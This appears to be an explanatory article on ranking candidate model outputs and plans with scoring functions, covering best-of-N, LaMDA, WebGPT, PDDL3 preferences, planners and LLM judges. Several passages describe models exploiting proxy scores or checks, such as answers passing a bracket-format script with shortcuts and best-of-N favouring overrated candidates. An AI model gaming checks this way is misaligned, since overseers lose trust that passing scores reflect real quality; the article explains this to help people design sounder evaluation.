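# Using heuristic scoring functions to rank candidate model outputs and plans

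## What it means to choose among candidates by score

Choosing by score is a way to get better results from a process whose output varies from run to run. A generator, now often a language model, produces several candidates for the same task, such as replies to a message, patches for a software bug or paths for a vehicle. A scoring function gives each candidate a number, and the system uses the candidate with the highest number. The scoring function, also called a verifier, critic or scorer, can be a hand-written rule, a program or another model. The whole procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates, and is also known as rejection sampling or reranking.

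Choosing by score suits requirements that have no pass-or-fail test. A program can check that an invoice has a date, but there is no such test for whether a letter is clear or a travel plan is convenient. Most people could still tell fairly easily which of two letters is clearer, and a score turns that rough ability to compare into something a computer can apply to every candidate.

Take a shop whose customer writes that a new kettle has arrived with a cracked lid. The shop's rules let staff send a replacement at once but allow a refund only after the kettle has come back. A language model writes three drafts of a reply:

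- Draft A apologises in one sentence and says that a new kettle will leave the warehouse tomorrow.
- Draft B offers the same replacement, but only in its last line, after three paragraphs on how couriers handle parcels.
- Draft C is short and the friendliest of the three, and it promises an immediate refund with no return.

The rule about refunds is a hard requirement, meaning that breaking it rules out a candidate however good it is otherwise. Clarity, warmth and brevity are soft requirements. They make a reply better or worse, but the shop could still send a reply that is a little cold. Suppose a scoring function for clarity and courtesy gives draft A 7 points out of 10, draft B 6 and draft C 9. If the shop chose by score alone, it would send C and break its own rules. If it removed C first and ranked the other two, it would send A.

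The 7 that draft A received is a proxy score. It stands in for true quality, which is how good the reply is by the standard the shop cares about, such as whether the customer understands what will happen next and stays a customer. The shop uses the proxy because it can't observe true quality before it sends the reply, and observing it afterwards takes time and money. The score is heuristic, meaning that higher-scoring replies tend to be better, but a reply that scores 7 isn't guaranteed to be better than one that scores 6. For example, a shop that scored drafts only by length, with shorter drafts scoring higher, might do rather well until the generator produced a draft that said only "Noted", which would score high without telling the customer what will happen next.

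*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test program called GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". When human raters judged only whether its replies made sense in context, it scored 70%, higher than some large dialogue models. The raters judged correctly, since "Ok" makes sense almost anywhere, but making sense is too small a part of what people want from a conversation to serve as the whole score.

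The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which OpenAI quotes in a post on the mathematics of best-of-N: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Best-of-N makes the proxy score a target each time it runs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) explains that quality can fall as N grows because, with enough candidates, best-of-N can favour those that the scoring function overrates. OpenAI's usual proxy is a model that predicts human preferences, and OpenAI notes, though its analysis sets this aside, that those preferences can themselves miss what people care about. "True quality" in an experiment is therefore nearly always another measurement, though a better or more independent one.

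### Order and distance

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so any rescaling that keeps the same order leaves the choice unchanged. If the shop's scoring function had given draft A 7,000 points and draft B 6, the shop would still send A. The scale can also drift between tasks. A scoring function that inflates the scores of all replies about kettles and lowers those of all replies about toasters doesn't change the shop's choices, because the shop never compares a kettle reply with a toaster reply.

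Ranks also show how selective the procedure is. A reply's rank can be expressed as the fraction of the generator's possible replies to this customer that have a lower proxy score, so a reply at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the others. The best of N independent draws ranks below *u* only if all N of them do, which has probability *u* to the power N. On average the winner then ranks at N/(N+1), which is 0.75 for three drafts and about 0.985 for 64. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% is 3% with three drafts and 47% with 64 (Gui and colleagues put the second figure at about half). These figures describe only rank by proxy score, and whether the highest-ranked replies are also good is an empirical question.

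Other uses of a score depend on the distances between numbers. Suppose the shop scores clarity and warmth separately, with draft A getting 8 and 5 and draft B getting 5 and 9. The sums are 13 and 14, so B wins. Now suppose a second warmth scorer ranks the drafts in the same order but gives lower scores at the top of the scale, so B gets 7 instead of 9. The sums become 13 and 12, and A wins, even though A is still ranked clearer and B warmer. Adding the scores treats a point of clarity as equal to a point of warmth, which is arbitrary unless we know how points on the two scales compare. Averages over many tasks have the same weakness, though some ways of combining scores are less exposed to it than others.

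A ranking alone cannot show whether any candidate is good enough, because it only compares candidates with each other. Best-of-N selection, for example, returns the highest-ranked of three drafts even if all three are bad.

Some scoring functions are designed so that the distance between scores is meaningful. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model, which learns to score outputs from human comparisons, here between pairs of answers to the same question. They scaled its output so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points means about 88%. An average gain of half a point can therefore be interpreted in terms of people's likely choices,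 unlike the same gain on the shop's ten-point scale.

### LaMDA's filter and ranking rule

LaMDA, a family of dialogue models that Google described in 2022, chose among candidate replies by score even before it was fine-tuned on human ratings. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, generated 16 replies and returned the one with the highest score, which was computed from the reply's length and its probability under the model. This score requires no human labels, but it is only a rough measure of quality, since a probable reply can easily be dull.

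Thoppilan and colleagues replaced it with scores learned from people. Crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the context, and interesting. Five people rated every reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three said yes. Labels for safety came from a separate set of conversations, in some of which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. Using one network for both meant that scoring took little extra computation. After writing a reply, the network needed to process only a few more tokens (the word fragments a language model works in) to give the probability of each rating.

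At the moment of answering, the system first dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sent the top one. With invented numbers, a reply of "I don't know" might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of 2.92. A reply that engages with the question, at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, totals 3.65 and wins in spite of being slightly less certain to make sense. The two extra terms are what keep GenericBot from winning.

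The rule uses the size of the differences between scores. A loss of 0.1 in the probability of being sensible cancels a gain of 0.3 in the probability of being specific, and this trade-off makes sense because all the terms are probabilities. The factor of three is not derived from anything, though. Thoppilan and colleagues say that it worked well for all their metrics, and most weights of this kind are chosen the same way.

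Safety was a hard requirement in LaMDA, so the filter rejected any candidate that scored below the safety threshold, however charming the reply. But the safety score was a prediction by the same fallible network, so the strict rule did not guarantee that unsafe replies would be detected.

### Selecting finished candidates and training the generator

The same scores can also be used to select training data. The LaMDA team ran its safety and quality scorers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the generator further on those. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), the announcement for a general audience, describes the aim as increasing the proportion of good candidates. The reported gains in safety and quality come from the filter, the ranking and this extra training together, so they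 don't measure the effect of ranking alone.

Selection doesn't change the generator. It takes extra compute on every request, because the system must produce N candidates to use one, and it can't choose a reply that the generator never produced. But it is easy to undo. Gui and colleagues point out that when selection goes wrong, the model's weights haven't changed, and that drawing fewer candidates, which also takes less compute, fixes the problem. Training on a score changes the weights, which affects every later output. It uses most of its compute once, in advance, and a flaw in the score becomes part of the generator.

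WebGPT allows a fairly direct comparison. The system was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through text commands and write answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then used their reward model in two ways. In one, they adjusted the imitation-trained model's weights with reinforcement learning so that its answers would score higher. In the other, they left the weights unchanged, had the model write 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question, and kept the answer that the reward model ranked first.

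People preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to the plain imitation-trained model's answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the reinforcement-learning version. Combining selection with reinforcement learning brought little improvement over selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Making sixty-four attempts uses far more computation at answering time than making one. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes many attempts visits many more pages and can judge with hindsight which visits were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained and best-of-n systems, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning of its settings, which selection does not. None of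 these reasons makes selection better in general, and the team found reinforcement learning somewhat useful when computation at answering time was limited. For a fixed amount of computation, it was usually efficient to draw some extra answers but not too many, since the same computation could be used for a larger model.

Selection also changes the generator's outputs less than reinforcement learning does. OpenAI measures this change by KL divergence, which compares the new distribution of outputs with the original one and is expressed in nats. For best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In the settings OpenAI had studied by then, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates per request to reach the same divergence.

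Developers still use much the same procedure as LaMDA. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives two sets of coding results. For the higher set, the company ran several attempts at each problem in parallel, discarded patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. Anthropic reported 79.4% for Claude Opus 4 and 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 72.5% and 72.7% without the extra attempts and selection. A person can also make the final choice. In the code editor Cursor, a command named after best-of-N gives one task to several models at once, and a supervising agent comments on the results before the user picks one.

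## Deciding which requirements filter and which score

LaMDA dropped unsafe replies before it ranked the rest, and Anthropic's coding runs threw out patches that broke visible tests before a scoring model chose among the others. Both required someone to decide beforehand which requirements would exclude a candidate and which would only change its rank. You can decide most cases by asking three questions. Can a program check the requirement? Would the user accept any candidate that breaks it? If so, could other merits make up for the breach?

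The first question decides what does the checking, and the other two decide whether the requirement filters or scores. The shop with the cracked kettle has requirements of every combination:

| | A program can check it | Checking it takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **A breach rules the letter out** | The letter quotes the right order number | The letter promises no refund before the kettle comes back |
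| **A breach makes the letter worse** | The letter has fewer than 120 words | The letter sounds friendly |

A program can count words exactly, but the shop would still send a good letter of 130 words. The shop can't tolerate a breach of the refund rule, but a letter can promise money in so many ways ("we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket") that a search for the word "refund" would miss some. A person or a language model has to apply that rule, and either can make mistakes.

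The third question matters for requirements that the shop would break only if it had to. It might send an English letter to a customer who wrote in Welsh if it had no Welsh draft, but it would never choose an English letter over a Welsh one because the English one was warmer. Such a requirement needs strict priority rather than a weight. Other requirements are best split into a filter and a score. If 130 words is acceptable and 900 is not, the shop can reject letters over 300 words and score the rest for brevity.

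The first two questions are easy to confuse. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models to follow instructions, sorts the constraints in each instruction into soft ones, which are "subjectively assessed", and hard ones, which are "objectively verifiable". By these definitions the word limit is hard and the refund rule is soft, the reverse of how the shop treats them. Scripts check the hard constraints and a language model checks the soft ones, but despite the names, the training reward enforces both equally strictly. An answer that fails any check gets zero, whether it fails on writing style or on format.

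A program can also check a requirement exactly and still pass an answer that doesn't do what the user meant. Guo and colleagues describe an instruction to write a blog title inside double angle brackets. A script that looks for the brackets will pass an answer that contains only the word "title" in brackets. To catch such answers, the team had a language model also check whether the answer did what the user meant. On a set of trap instructions, this cut the share of answers that used such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%.

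### Preferences in PDDL3

Automated planning has a notation that separates how strict a requirement is from how it is checked. PDDL, the standard language of the International Planning Competition, describes a starting state, the available actions and a goal, and a planner searches for actions that reach the goal. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, by Gerevini and Long, extended the language for the fifth competition. Every valid plan must satisfy a strong constraint. Breaking a soft constraint, which is labelled as a preference in the problem description, never makes a plan invalid and can affect only the metric, a formula that the planner tries to minimise. In the metric, the term "is-violated" gives the number of preferences with a certain name that the plan breaks.

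Suppose a truck must deliver a package to London. The haulier would also like the truck to be clean at the end, and would like it to pass through no town twice. With invented weights of 5 and 7, the metric is:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated clean))
                     (* 7 (is-violated no-repeat))))
```

Three plans might then compare as follows:

| Plan | Delivers the package | Truck ends clean | No town twice | Penalty |
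|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive straight there on muddy roads | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| B: deliver, then double back to a truck wash | yes | yes | no | 7 |
| C: stay in the depot | no | yes | yes | 0, but invalid |

The planner chooses plan A. A plan that broke both preferences would have a penalty of 12. Plan C, in which the truck never leaves, has the lowest penalty, and the planner rejects it only because delivery is a strong constraint. If the haulier had made delivery a third preference with a weight of 4, plan C would have a penalty of 4 and the planner would choose it.

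The weights can express priorities as well as trade-offs. Gerevini and Long give an example with three preferences weighted 10, 5 and 1, in which a plan that breaks the first and third scores 11 and loses to a plan that breaks the second and third and scores 6. Since 10 is more than 5 and 1 together, a plan that breaks the first preference always loses to one that keeps it. This is harder to arrange when the metric also includes a quantity such as fuel or time, because the weight must exceed any amount the plan could use, and the author may not know that amount. Gerevini and Long suggest replacing the total time *T* with 1 − 1/*T*, which never reaches 1. A plan that keeps the preference and takes 1,000 hours then scores 0.999, and a plan that breaks it and takes two hours scores 1.5. (The method needs every plan to last at least one unit of time, since shorter plans make the term negative.)

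The wording of a preference also affects a plan's penalty. A plan in which six tourists miss Paris has one violation if the preference is that all tourists visit Paris, but six if each tourist has a separate preference under the same name. PDDL3 doesn't measure how badly a plan breaks a preference, so a delivery one minute late gets the same penalty as one a day late. Gerevini and Long list degrees of violation as a possible extension.

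### Stating requirements to a language-model planner

Few people outside planning research write PDDL, whereas a language model accepts requirements in ordinary sentences. But it doesn't guarantee that its plan will meet them. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can't plan alone and proposes a framework called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests plans, and external critics test them and return criticisms until a plan passes. Any guarantee comes from the critics, so it extends only to properties they can check soundly.

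Correctness is often easier to check formally than style. Simple arithmetic can check whether a player has combined four numbers to make 24, but there is no formal measure of whether a revision has improved an essay, so Kambhampati and colleagues say little can be concluded about a model's criticisms of the essay. They also report that GPT-4 did worse at map-colouring puzzles when it reviewed its own answers, because it failed to recognise some correct answers and replaced them. Newer models may review their work much better, but a fallible reviewer still can't guarantee that an answer is correct.

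*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner of this kind for everyday users. GPT-4 drafts a plan and translates the user's requirements into formal rules about the order and timing of events, which the user confirms in plain English. A model checker, a program that examines every state a plan passes through, then reports any broken rules. Before the check, the user sets a "flexibility slider" for each rule. Breaking a rule set to 100% makes the plan invalid, while breaking one set lower leaves the plan valid and sends the user a notice. The system is also less likely to check rules with lower settings, because it samples the rules for each check and favours stricter ones.

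A setting of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a rule matters half as much as one at 100%. In a study with 12 participants, four said that they couldn't tell what a percentage did, and some set the sliders by trial and error. Ten used the numbers to express needs and priorities, while six raised the setting for rules that the model kept missing and lowered it for rules that it already followed. Two people might then set the same rule to 90%, one because it was important and the other because the model often missed it. Participants still rated VeriPlan as less useful without the sliders, though the differences in perceived performance, ease of use and satisfaction were not significant.

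*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sliders with two categories, hard and soft constraints, partly because earlier research had found that people readily separate "must" from "should" but struggle to choose exact weights. For hard constraints, a language model translates the user's sentence into formal logic and a model checker tests the plan against it. For soft constraints, a GPT-4 judge gives the plan one to five stars and an explanation. The system writes three candidate plans for each request and lists them by the number of hard constraints they break, fewest first. The stars appear next to each plan but don't affect the order, and the user makes the final choice.

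Hard constraints in U-Define therefore don't filter out plans. If all three candidates break a hard constraint, the user still sees them all, and the ranking treats every breach as equal. A family holiday plan whose only breach is leaving out a child's diabetes medication would tie with one whose only breach is putting two museum visits in the wrong order, and would rank above a plan with two minor breaches. This may be acceptable when a person reads the list of breaches before choosing, but a system that automatically took the first plan would need to remove invalid plans.

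The model checker's results are also only as reliable as the translation. Lee and colleagues report 83% accuracy for 36 translated rules, but this measures how closely the text of each translation matched a version written by hand, not how many rules had the right meaning. For example, one translation changed a requirement to give the cook a snack during cooking into a requirement to give a snack at some point, which a snack after dinner would satisfy.

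To test the two categories, the team asked 12 people to plan a family trip to Venice, a wedding or a dinner party. Each person used four versions of the system in random order: one with both hard and soft constraints, one with only soft, one with only hard, and one with neither. Participants filled in questionnaires after each version, and the team counted how often they went back to fix constraints.

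People rated the version with both hard and soft constraints higher than the version with neither on performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and it needed fewer fixes. They also found it more useful and satisfying than the hard-only version, although they made more changes with it. Some of that gap may come from speed, since each model check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from trying things out. The full version needed fewer fixes than the soft-only version, but none of the ratings differed significantly, though a study with 12 participants could easily have missed a modest difference. The clearest benefit of adding hard constraints to soft ones was less work for the user. The study measured only people's opinions and edits, so it doesn't show whether the plans were better.

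According to the interviews, nine participants entered their hard constraints first and then adjusted the soft ones, and five changed a preference to a hard constraint after a plan failed to meet it. Calling a constraint hard also raised participants' expectations of the system. Six were more frustrated when it misread a hard constraint or missed a breach, and some found a single such error unacceptable. One participant asked how a plan that broke hard constraints could have five stars. The judge had rated only the soft constraints, so both results could be right, but the display made them look contradictory.

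A second study had six professionals plan tasks from their own work, such as a graduation ceremony or a bathroom renovation. They relied much more on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, such as a budget of $3,500 or at least one speaker from the faculty, were easy for a program to check but didn't fit U-Define's logic, which deals with the order of events. Whether a program can check a rule therefore depends on which program is available. All six also struggled to recall and enter the many rules they normally followed without thinking, and a filter can't apply any rules they leave out.

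### When a requirement is in the wrong category

Language models also make mistakes about priority when they have to weigh the requirements themselves. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested two models on 134 travel requests with a fixed budget. After the model wrote a plan, the user added a preference, such as eating at a certain type of restaurant a certain number of times "if possible". The researchers had set each budget too low to meet the preference along with all the other requirements, so the right response was to keep to the budget and give up the preference. Instead, GPT-4o met the preference and broke the budget in 59% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 62%. They kept to the budget and gave up the preference in only 10% and 5% of cases, respectively.

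Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The preference always came second, so the test also can't show whether the models misjudged its importance or followed the latest request. A related experiment suggests that order matters. GPT-4o met the budget in 63% of plans when the user introduced it last, but in 47% when the user introduced another constraint last. Either way, having a program add up the prices and reject plans over budget is safer than relying on the planner to treat the budget as the stricter requirement.

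The same travel requests show the effect of misclassifying a requirement. If the restaurant preference is treated as hard, no plan can satisfy every requirement, so the filter rejects them all. If the budget is treated as soft, with a weight of 5 against 7 for the restaurants, a plan that overspends loses 5 points and one that skips the restaurants loses 7, so the system will choose to overspend. A driving system that adds safety and progress into one score has the same problem as the soft budget, because it can pick an unsafe manoeuvre that makes enough progress.

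Treating preferences as hard requirements can eliminate every candidate, even when the preferences don't conflict. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten preferences, independently of the others. It then has about an 11% chance of meeting all ten, and there is about a 40% chance that no plan in a batch of eight will meet them all. If the preferences only affect the score, the system can still choose a plan that meets nine.

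If the list is empty, the generator may have missed a valid plan, so the result doesn't prove that the requirements conflict. In an example from VeriPlan, a counsellor must walk three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving the second relative alone with either of the others. The user sets every rule to 100%, sees the first few plans fail, and lowers one rule to 50% so that the counsellor might take two people at once. But the one-at-a-time rule is a hospital safety protocol, and a valid plan exists. The counsellor takes the second relative across, then takes the first across and brings the second back, then takes the third across and returns for the second. One participant learned from the system's suggestions that people could go back to the waiting room. Before relaxing a hard requirement, it is therefore worth generating more candidates or, if the rules are formal enough,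 using a solver that can prove that no valid plan exists.

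## Turning one soft requirement into a number

After the filters remove the invalid candidates, soft requirements rank the rest. Many soft requirements start out vague. Suppose the shop with the cracked kettle wants its letters to "be considerate". It could write a formula that measures signs of consideration, write criteria and have a language model judge each letter against them, or collect people's choices between pairs of letters and train a model to predict those choices.

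### A hand-written measure

A hand-written measure uses things that a program can count. The shop might score each letter as

2 × (1 if the letter apologises) − (number of tasks for the customer) − 0.01 × (words before the offer of a replacement)

The program detects an apology by searching for "sorry" or "apologise", and a task by searching for phrases such as "please send us". Suppose drafts A and B both apologise and give the customer no task. Draft A offers the new kettle after 12 words, so it scores 1.88. Draft B discusses couriers for 240 words first, so it scores −0.40. Draft A is the more considerate letter, and the formula shows that it scored higher because it made the offer sooner.

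Suppose the generator writes another draft: "We are sorry that you dropped your kettle. A new one will leave the warehouse tomorrow." The offer comes after 8 words, so this draft scores 1.92 and beats draft A, although it blames the customer for a lid that was cracked on arrival. The formula measures whether a letter apologises and how soon it makes the offer, but not what the apology says. A penalty for "you dropped" would miss other ways of blaming the customer, just as a search for "refund" misses some promises of money.

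Hand-written measures suit plans better than they suit prose, because a plan often contains the quantities that matter. A considerate itinerary for elderly parents might have few train changes, no departures before nine and short waits, and a program can read all of this from the timetable.

A measure is worth testing on labelled examples before anyone relies on it. Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *SBCO*, describe a system in which a language model writes a small program to check each constraint on a travel plan or shopping cart. The system compares each program's results with known passes and failures, and keeps the program only if its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is at least 0.80 and its recall (the share of relevant cases that it detects) is at least 0.55. Some constraints never get a program, because the plan's fields don't contain the necessary information.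 Programs that scored at least 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and recall, accounted for 86% of the system's improvement. Consideration is vaguer than the constraints these programs checked, but the shop could run the same test on fifty letters that its staff had sorted by hand.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that using length penalties that always applied to train reasoning models made their reasoning collapse. A penalty that starts at 120 words would be safer for the shop, because penalising every word would favour a reply as short as "Noted".

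### Writing criteria for a judge

A language model would probably detect that the last draft blames the customer, so the shop could use one as a judge. In the simplest prompt, the shop asks it to rate how considerate a letter is on a scale from 1 to 10. But the score then depends on the model's interpretation of "considerate", and the shop can't tell from a 6 what was wrong with the letter. A rubric, which is a list of written criteria, usually with weights, helps with both problems.

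Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for questions about images, following four rules. Each criterion should cover a single point, and the list should cover everything vital. No criterion should go beyond what the user asked for, and each should rest on observable facts. By these rules, "the letter is warm and brief" is a poor criterion because it covers two points, and "the customer will feel valued" is a poor one because the judge can't observe it. The shop might arrive at this list:

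| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The letter says in its first two sentences what the shop will do | 3 |
| The letter suggests that the customer caused the damage (a fault to avoid) | 3 |
| The letter apologises for the broken kettle | 2 |
| The letter asks for information that the shop already has (a fault to avoid) | 2 |
| The letter gives the day on which the new kettle will leave | 1 |

The weights follow Yu and colleagues' scale, in which 3 is for a point where any omission is a definite error, 2 is for something that clearly improves the answer, and 1 is for a helpful extra. In the prompts of *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge looks at one criterion at a time and answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. When the criterion describes a fault, the program reverses the score and records PRESENT as 0, so that a letter doesn't gain points for blaming the customer.

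A letter could meet all of these criteria and still sound bored. The rule about observable facts therefore conflicts with the rule about covering everything vital. The shop could add "the tone is kind", but such judgements are less reliable. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's yes-or-no decisions by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, after weighting. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and fewer were about facts or definite constraints.

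Rubrics can make a judge more accurate, though not on every kind of task. Yu and colleagues tested two open-weight judges on five sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. With rubrics, average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.8% for one judge and from 73.9% to 75.1% for the other. On one set, however, both judges did worse with rubrics.

### Turning the judge's answer into a score

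A yes-or-no answer is easy to understand but produces many ties. Language models compute a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities contain more information than the word that the model outputs. Xie and colleagues use them to compute

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

for each criterion, and count a positive Δ as a yes. To get a score between 0 and 1, they use the sigmoid function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which here equals P(Yes) divided by P(Yes) + P(No). If the judge gives one letter a 90% probability of "Yes" and 10% of "No", Δ is 2.20 and the score is 0.90. If it gives another letter 60% and 30%, with the rest on other words, Δ is 0.69 and the score is 0.67. Both letters would get a plain "yes", but the probabilities rank the first one higher. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same ratio, adding up all the tokens that can express each verdict, and notes that the bare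 verdict loses most of the information needed for ranking.

Using the probabilities helped some of Xie and colleagues' judges more than others. The team measured macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal importance, on science questions with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. A judge with 8 billion parameters scored 0.61 with written verdicts and 0.76 with Δ, while a judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.44 with written verdicts and 0.45 with Δ. But a simple classifier trained on the smaller model's internal activations scored 0.84, so the model contained useful information that neither its written verdicts nor its token probabilities captured. The classifier needed labelled answers to 1,000 questions, and a high score means only that its verdicts matched GPT-4o's labels.

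For graded ratings, the equivalent method is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a judge rates two letters from 1 to 9. It gives each letter a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for the first letter and on a 4 for the second. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that two different distributions can have the same most likely score but different averages.

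*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average rating with the most likely rating in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and the average was more accurate in 92. Using the most likely rating on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o scored 17% of answer pairs as ties and Llama 3.1 8B scored 35% as ties. The average picked the better answer in about 70% of those tied pairs. Lengthening the scale to 99 points was less reliable, since it reduced Llama's ties to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%. For software agents, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27% tie rate with ordinary ratings.

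Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before rating can weaken the method. After writing its reasons, the judge usually puts most of the probability on one rating. Wang and colleagues found that, when they used the average, GPT-4o's accuracy at rating single answers was 87.4% with reasoning and 88.0% without, while Llama's was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Both judges date from 2024, and the difference was already small for the stronger one.

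### Repeating the judgement

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the shop can ask the same question several times and combine the answers. Yu and colleagues have the judge grade each criterion three times as 0, 0.5 or 1, then take the median. If the three grades are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The median ignores one stray answer, but the mean is more useful for separating close candidates because it reflects the judge's uncertainty. *Judging the Judges* (2026) takes each judge's probability-weighted rating and averages the ratings across different judges, giving more weight to the confident ones.

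The number of repeats needed depends on the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose between two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. The rate varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the tasks exceeded 20%. It took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary candidates. Picking the wrong candidate also matters least when the candidates are close in quality.

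Narrow criteria may need fewer repeats. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge checked ten worked solutions ten times each, and its rubric verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. The tasks and judges differ from Yagubyan's, and ten solutions is a very small sample, so this is weak evidence that splitting up a question makes the answers more stable.

Repetition removes random variation but not a consistent preference. If a judge likes long letters, the median of eleven judgements will like them too.

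### Scoring candidates singly or in pairs

The judge can also compare two letters and pick the more considerate one, instead of rating each separately. People often find comparing easier than rating, and some language models are more accurate when they compare. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when it compared two answers directly and 88.0% when it rated them separately. Smaller judges often did better with separate ratings.

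However, comparing answers directly can make irrelevant differences matter more. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of answers for which they knew each judge's preference. They had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it rated them separately. The judges were four open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

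Another of Tripathi and colleagues' experiments tested whether separate ratings are more stable only because they are less sensitive to everything, including quality. It used answers that broke one or more formatting instructions. Making the faulty answer sound assertive barely changed how often separate ratings put the correct answer first, but it made direct comparison much less accurate, especially when the fault was small. When both answers followed every instruction, separate ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparison produced a tie in at most about 7%.

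Whether these results should worry the shop depends on what it wants to measure. The instructions for the "flattering" rewrite asked for the highest degree of courtesy and thoughtfulness, and for a considerate tone. Those qualities are a distraction when judging formatting, but they are close to what the shop asked for. A judge comparing how considerate letters are should favor courtesy somewhat, but it may give courtesy more weight than practical help.

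Comparisons also cost more as the number of candidates grows. Comparing every pair among N candidates takes N(N−1)/2 judgements, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with a tournament in two stages. They first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. The k candidates with the best results become "pivots", and every other candidate then meets only the pivots, which also meet each other. The total is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2. With three pivots:

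| Candidates | Rating each once | Ring and three pivots | Every pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 58 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 250 | 2,016 |

Comparing every pair of three letters takes three judgements, the same as rating each letter, so the number of judgements is a reason to avoid comparisons only when there are many candidates. Comparisons can also form cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 7.6% of cases with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and in 10.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A tournament handles cycles by counting wins, but the winner may then depend on which pairs were compared.

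### Learning a score from comparisons

If people have already chosen between many pairs of letters, the shop can train a reward model on their choices instead of defining consideration. The reward model reads one letter and outputs a number, *r*. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which says that the probability of preferring letter A to letter B is

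P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose letter A has a score of 1.2 and letter B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that A is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. WebGPT's reward model used the same scale.

Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the choices in the data. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

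The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the person chose A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if they chose B. Each training step changes the scores to reduce the loss. The push on the difference between the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the letter the person didn't choose, so surprising choices change the model more than expected ones. If the person chose A, the scores are pushed further apart with a strength of 0.31, and if they chose B, the push is in the other direction with a strength of 0.69.

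Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every letter's score changes no prediction. Giving each letter a single number rules out preference cycles, but it hides disagreement. If half the customers strongly prefer a brief apology and the other half strongly prefer a long one, the two letters get about the same score, just as they would if no customer had a preference.

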